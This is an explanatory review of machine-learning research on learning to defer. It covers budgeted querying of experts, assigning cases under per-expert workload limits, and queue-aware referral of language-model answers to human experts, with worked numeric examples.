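Learning to defer usually requires every expert's answer to every training case. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, ask at most one expert per case. Their program keeps a set of candidate rules for assigning cases. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask that expert if the remaining rules disagree about how suitable the expert is. It gives more weight to answers it was less likely to collect, to keep the sample unbiased.

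On ten datasets, the program matched the accuracy of the usual method with less than 40% of the queries when there were two experts, and less than 30% when there were more. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one expert per case, which alone cuts queries to 50% with two experts and to 4% with 26. The experts were simulated, each always right about one category and guessing on the rest. The program also needs the correct label for every training case.

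### Limits on each expert's workload

A budget limits the total number of questions, but a good expert can still end up with all of them. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give each expert a fixed share of the work. They prove that the best rule subtracts a price from each expert's accuracy and assigns the case to whoever has the highest result:

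score of an expert = chance of being right on this case − price of that expert's time

In a made-up example, an engineer is right 95% of the time about foundations and 99% about walls, while a builder is right 60% of the time about foundations and 95% about walls. Half the questions concern foundations and half concern walls, and the engineer can take only half of all questions. The engineer's advantage is 35 percentage points on foundations and 4 on walls. If the engineer is asked only when the advantage exceeds a threshold between those two figures, the engineer gets the foundations and the builder gets the walls. With this split, 95% of the answers are right, compared with 87% when the questions are divided at random.

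The system doesn't know in advance how large a penalty to place on choosing each expert, so it adjusts the penalties as it goes. An expert's penalty rises with each case they receive and falls with each case they don't. If an expert should get a tenth of the cases, receiving one raises their penalty by as much as missing nine lowers it. The system learns each expert's strengths from the correct answers, which it receives after each decision.

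Wu and colleagues tested this mostly on pairs of AI models, including two trained on medical images from different hospitals. With an even split of the work, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a benchmark that had no workload limits and had all the test answers in advance. In another test, a person and a neural network shared the job of classifying noisy photographs. Assigning work based on the case beat random assignment in every test, though the pair did not always beat its better member. Because the workload limits kept some work going to every expert, the system kept learning about all of them without deliberate experiments.

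Experts can also fall behind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a system in which a language model answers each question, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts. It refers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of referral, including the delay to everything behind it. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a referral costs 1, each waiting question costs 0.1 per round, and the experts have an even chance of clearing one question per round. If the model is right 80% of the time on similar questions, accepting its answer costs 2 on average. Referring the question costs 1.1 if nobody is waiting and 2.1 if five others are, so the system should accept the answer when five are waiting. Later arrivals would further raise the cost of referring.

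The system can check the model's answer only by referring the question to an expert. If it overestimates the model's accuracy early on, it accepts the model's answers unchecked, and the estimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use a deliberately low estimate, which rises towards the measured accuracy as checked answers accumulate. In a test with 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account mattered a great deal when the experts couldn't keep up, but made no difference otherwise. However, these experts always give the correct answer, which is the strictest form of the near-optimality assumption.

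*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its experts come and go, like doctors working shifts, and become less accurate when tired. The system learns only whether the expert or model it chose was right, so it has to keep checking experts whose reliability may have changed since it last asked them.
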